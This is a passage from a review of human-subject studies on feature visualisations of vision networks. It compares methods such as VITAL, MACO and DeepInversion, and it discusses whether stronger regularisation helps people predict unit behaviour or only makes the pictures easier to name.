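People described VITAL's class visualisations far more accurately than DeepInversion's. They predicted the class outputs perfectly with either method, though VITAL made them more confident.

Both methods reached 100%, so this is weaker evidence than it looks, and a harder test might have separated them. It does show that people can make this kind of prediction from a picture they would struggle to name, and that improving the picture further makes it more recognisable without improving their answers.

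The comparison between VITAL and MACO on inner units points the same way, less cleanly. Good ratings became about ten times as common, while correct predictions rose by six percentage points. (The two studies used different questions, and MACO's 89% left at most 11 points to gain.)

A stronger prior could make predictions worse. The GoogLeNet unit whose first visualisation looked like the top of a dog's head responded mostly to fur. A strong enough learned prior would probably turn this image into a complete dog, which nearly everyone would name correctly. The complete dog would help viewers predict whether a dog or a pizza activates the unit more. But when asked whether hiding the dog's face or an equal area of its flank lowers the activation more, most would surely choose the face. A less attractive picture of plain fur would lead them to the better answer, the flank.

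The same problem could arise with the stem of VITAL's mushroom. The class output may hardly depend on the stem, but someone who had seen it in the picture would expect hiding it to change the output much more. No experiment has tested participants on this, although one would be inexpensive to run.

### Pictures and photographs together

In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues did not ask participants to choose between two images. The experiment covered six vision transformers, two trained on labelled images and four that were *foundation models*, which are large general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. The researchers analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. Like Zhou and colleagues, they tested features rather than single neurons. They took these features from each network's final representation.

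In each trial, participants saw a MACO visualisation, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps that marked where the feature was active in those photographs. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words. Clicking is a prediction about the network and describing is a kind of naming, so the experiment measures two of the three outcomes. But everyone saw the visualisations and photographs together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

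The four foundation models did worse than the labelled-image transformer of the same size, with median scores between 71 and 80 compared with 86, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is a click on the most active spot. DINOv2, one of the foundation models, had the lowest click score, but people were most confident when describing its features, which suggests that confidence is a poor guide to whether someone understands a feature.

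Across the six networks, click scores correlated at 0.84 with scores for how well descriptions fitted the photographs. This is some evidence against treating naming and predicting as unrelated skills, but it comes from only six networks and from changing the network rather than the regulariser. A network with clear, compact features would make both tasks easier, whereas a stronger prior changes only the picture and leaves the features as they are.

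### Nobody has tested strength alone

All the experiments on activation maximisation changed something other than regularisation strength. The two-photograph task and Zimmermann's work compared a fixed recipe with alternatives such as photographs. Fel and colleagues changed the treatment of the spectrum and the random transformations at the same time. Görgün and colleagues compared whole methods, and Colin and colleagues varied the network.

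Mahendran and Vedaldi's small study with volunteers comes closest to testing the effect of regularisation strength, since it varied strength and kept everything else fixed. But the pictures were reconstructions of photographs, and the volunteers judged how understandable they were, not what the network would do.

Accuracy rose from 82% with visualisations to 92% with photographs. This supports strong regularisation if photographs count as the strong end of the Distill spectrum. However, it provides little evidence about the effect of λ, because a photograph differs from a jittered visualisation in far more ways than changing λ could produce.

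A good experiment would show different people visualisations of the same unit made at different regularisation strengths. Some would name the unit, and others would predict the effect of hiding a patch. The experiment should use many units and ask few questions about each. In a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons, Colin and colleagues found that an estimate based on 30 units varied about half as much between simulated repeats as one based on three trials with a single image for every unit. Most of the units should be inner ones, since the name of a class output reveals too much. If people named units better at higher strengths but predicted no better, stronger regularisation would have made the pictures easier to read without making them more informative.

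### Useful without a guarantee

Despite these reservations, people who saw visualisations in the two-photograph task did far better than people who saw none. The theorems rule out a guarantee for every possible unit, but a method that works on most units in a trained classifier can still help a researcher study it. The benefit also doesn't seem to depend on choosing units that are easy to interpret. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, 36 of the 45 channels were a random sample, and accuracy was not significantly higher on the nine that the researchers had picked for being interpretable.

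A visualisation can also help people who don't much like it. On a scale from −100 to 100, the same participants gave the visualisations an average rating of about neutral for how intuitively they explained strongly activating photographs. Some found them exhausting. Four said their first gut feeling was more reliable, and the researchers were surprised by how often participants found the right image. Choosing a regulariser by how pleasing its pictures are could therefore mean discarding useful visualisations.

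How accurate a visualisation needs to be depends on how it is used. A picture that misleads viewers in roughly one case out of five, even on easy questions, is not accurate enough to settle what a unit detects. It is still a fairly good source of hypotheses, provided that someone then checks them on real inputs, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they edited the bird out of a photograph. Strongly activating photographs are a better place to start, since they are easy to obtain and people predict more accurately with them. Fel and colleagues also recommend using visualisations alongside other methods. If a visualisation suggests a different feature from the photographs, that is a good reason to hide the branch and measure the activation again.
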